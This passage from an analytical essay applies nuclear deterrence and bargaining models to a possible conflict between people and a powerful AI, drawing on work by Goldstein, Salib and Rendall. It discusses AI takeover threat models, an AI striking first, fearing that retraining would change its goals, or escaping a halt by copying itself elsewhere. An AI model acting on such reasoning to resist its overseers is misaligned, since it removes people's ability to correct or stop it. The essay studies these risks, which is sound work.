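Ellsberg's threshold and Kent's index describe the balance at one moment, so they are most useful when the balance changes slowly, as it usually did when a new missile took years to build. An AI's abilities may change faster, and in ways that are hard to forecast. Goldstein notes that the general accuracy of language models has improved predictably with each tenfold increase in data or computing power, while particular abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly. Overseers might therefore predict the next model's overall performance fairly well and still not know whether it could break into their network.

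Goldstein also quotes Levy on why a rapid shift in power is dangerous. Leaders treat its speed as a sign of how far it will go, and they have less time to build up their own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. In a rapid shift, overseers would feel more pressure to act early, like the people in the ten-year example.

An AI becomes stronger largely because its overseers train it and give it more computers. They can stop doing so and keep the present system running. Governments facing a rising rival rarely have such an option. Britain, for example, could not have stopped Germany's growth before 1914 without a war. Stopping could also reassure an AI that feared training would change its goals. Overseers lose this option once the AI can improve itself or has copies elsewhere, and a company that stops alone may lose business to its competitors.

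### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less in a war, and eventually strategic models no longer apply.

In his bargaining model, the largest share of the resources that people can keep in a peaceful settlement is 1 − p(1 − d), where p is the AI's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the resources that the war would destroy. In the earlier example of an even fight that destroys a fifth of the resources, people could keep up to 60 per cent. They have almost no bargaining power when the AI is nearly certain to win and the war would destroy very little. If the AI is 99 per cent likely to win and the war would destroy 1 per cent, people could keep at most 2 per cent. If those figures are 99.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent, they could keep at most 0.2 per cent.

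Rendall and colleagues doubt that people could analyse a conflict with a superintelligence. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. In their view, people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. Before then, each side might have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Strategic models therefore apply for a shorter period, but the most important decisions may fall within it.

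That period could be long. Salib and Goldstein expect most AIs in the short and medium term to be moderately powerful, and think some superintelligent systems might also count as moderately powerful because they would gain from trading with people. But if nobody can measure an AI's strength accurately, overseers may not know when the period has ended, and could keep offering bargains to a system that no longer needs them.

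Defenders of the nuclear comparison accept that the two cases differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists several differences, including the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private companies, and the fact that software is intangible. It argues that the comparison is still useful because nuclear strategists developed detailed theories of deterrence and stability that give researchers a language for high-stakes competition. Finding out that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. Salib and Goldstein similarly defend their game as a simplification that isolates the most important features of a complex situation.

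This defence is convincing when a model shows what follows from changing one condition. An AI that gets nothing from peace has a threshold of zero, whether it is one system or many and however fast it thinks. The defence is much weaker for estimates of how likely war is, because nobody has figures for AI as good as Kent's warhead counts.

The models also treat each side's goals as fixed, which was reasonable when neither superpower could change what the other wanted. This assumption leaves out what may be the overseers' best option, which is to give AI systems goals that people share. AI developers hope to do this, and if they succeed, neither side will have much to fight about. Whether they can depends on training, which first-strike theory doesn't cover.
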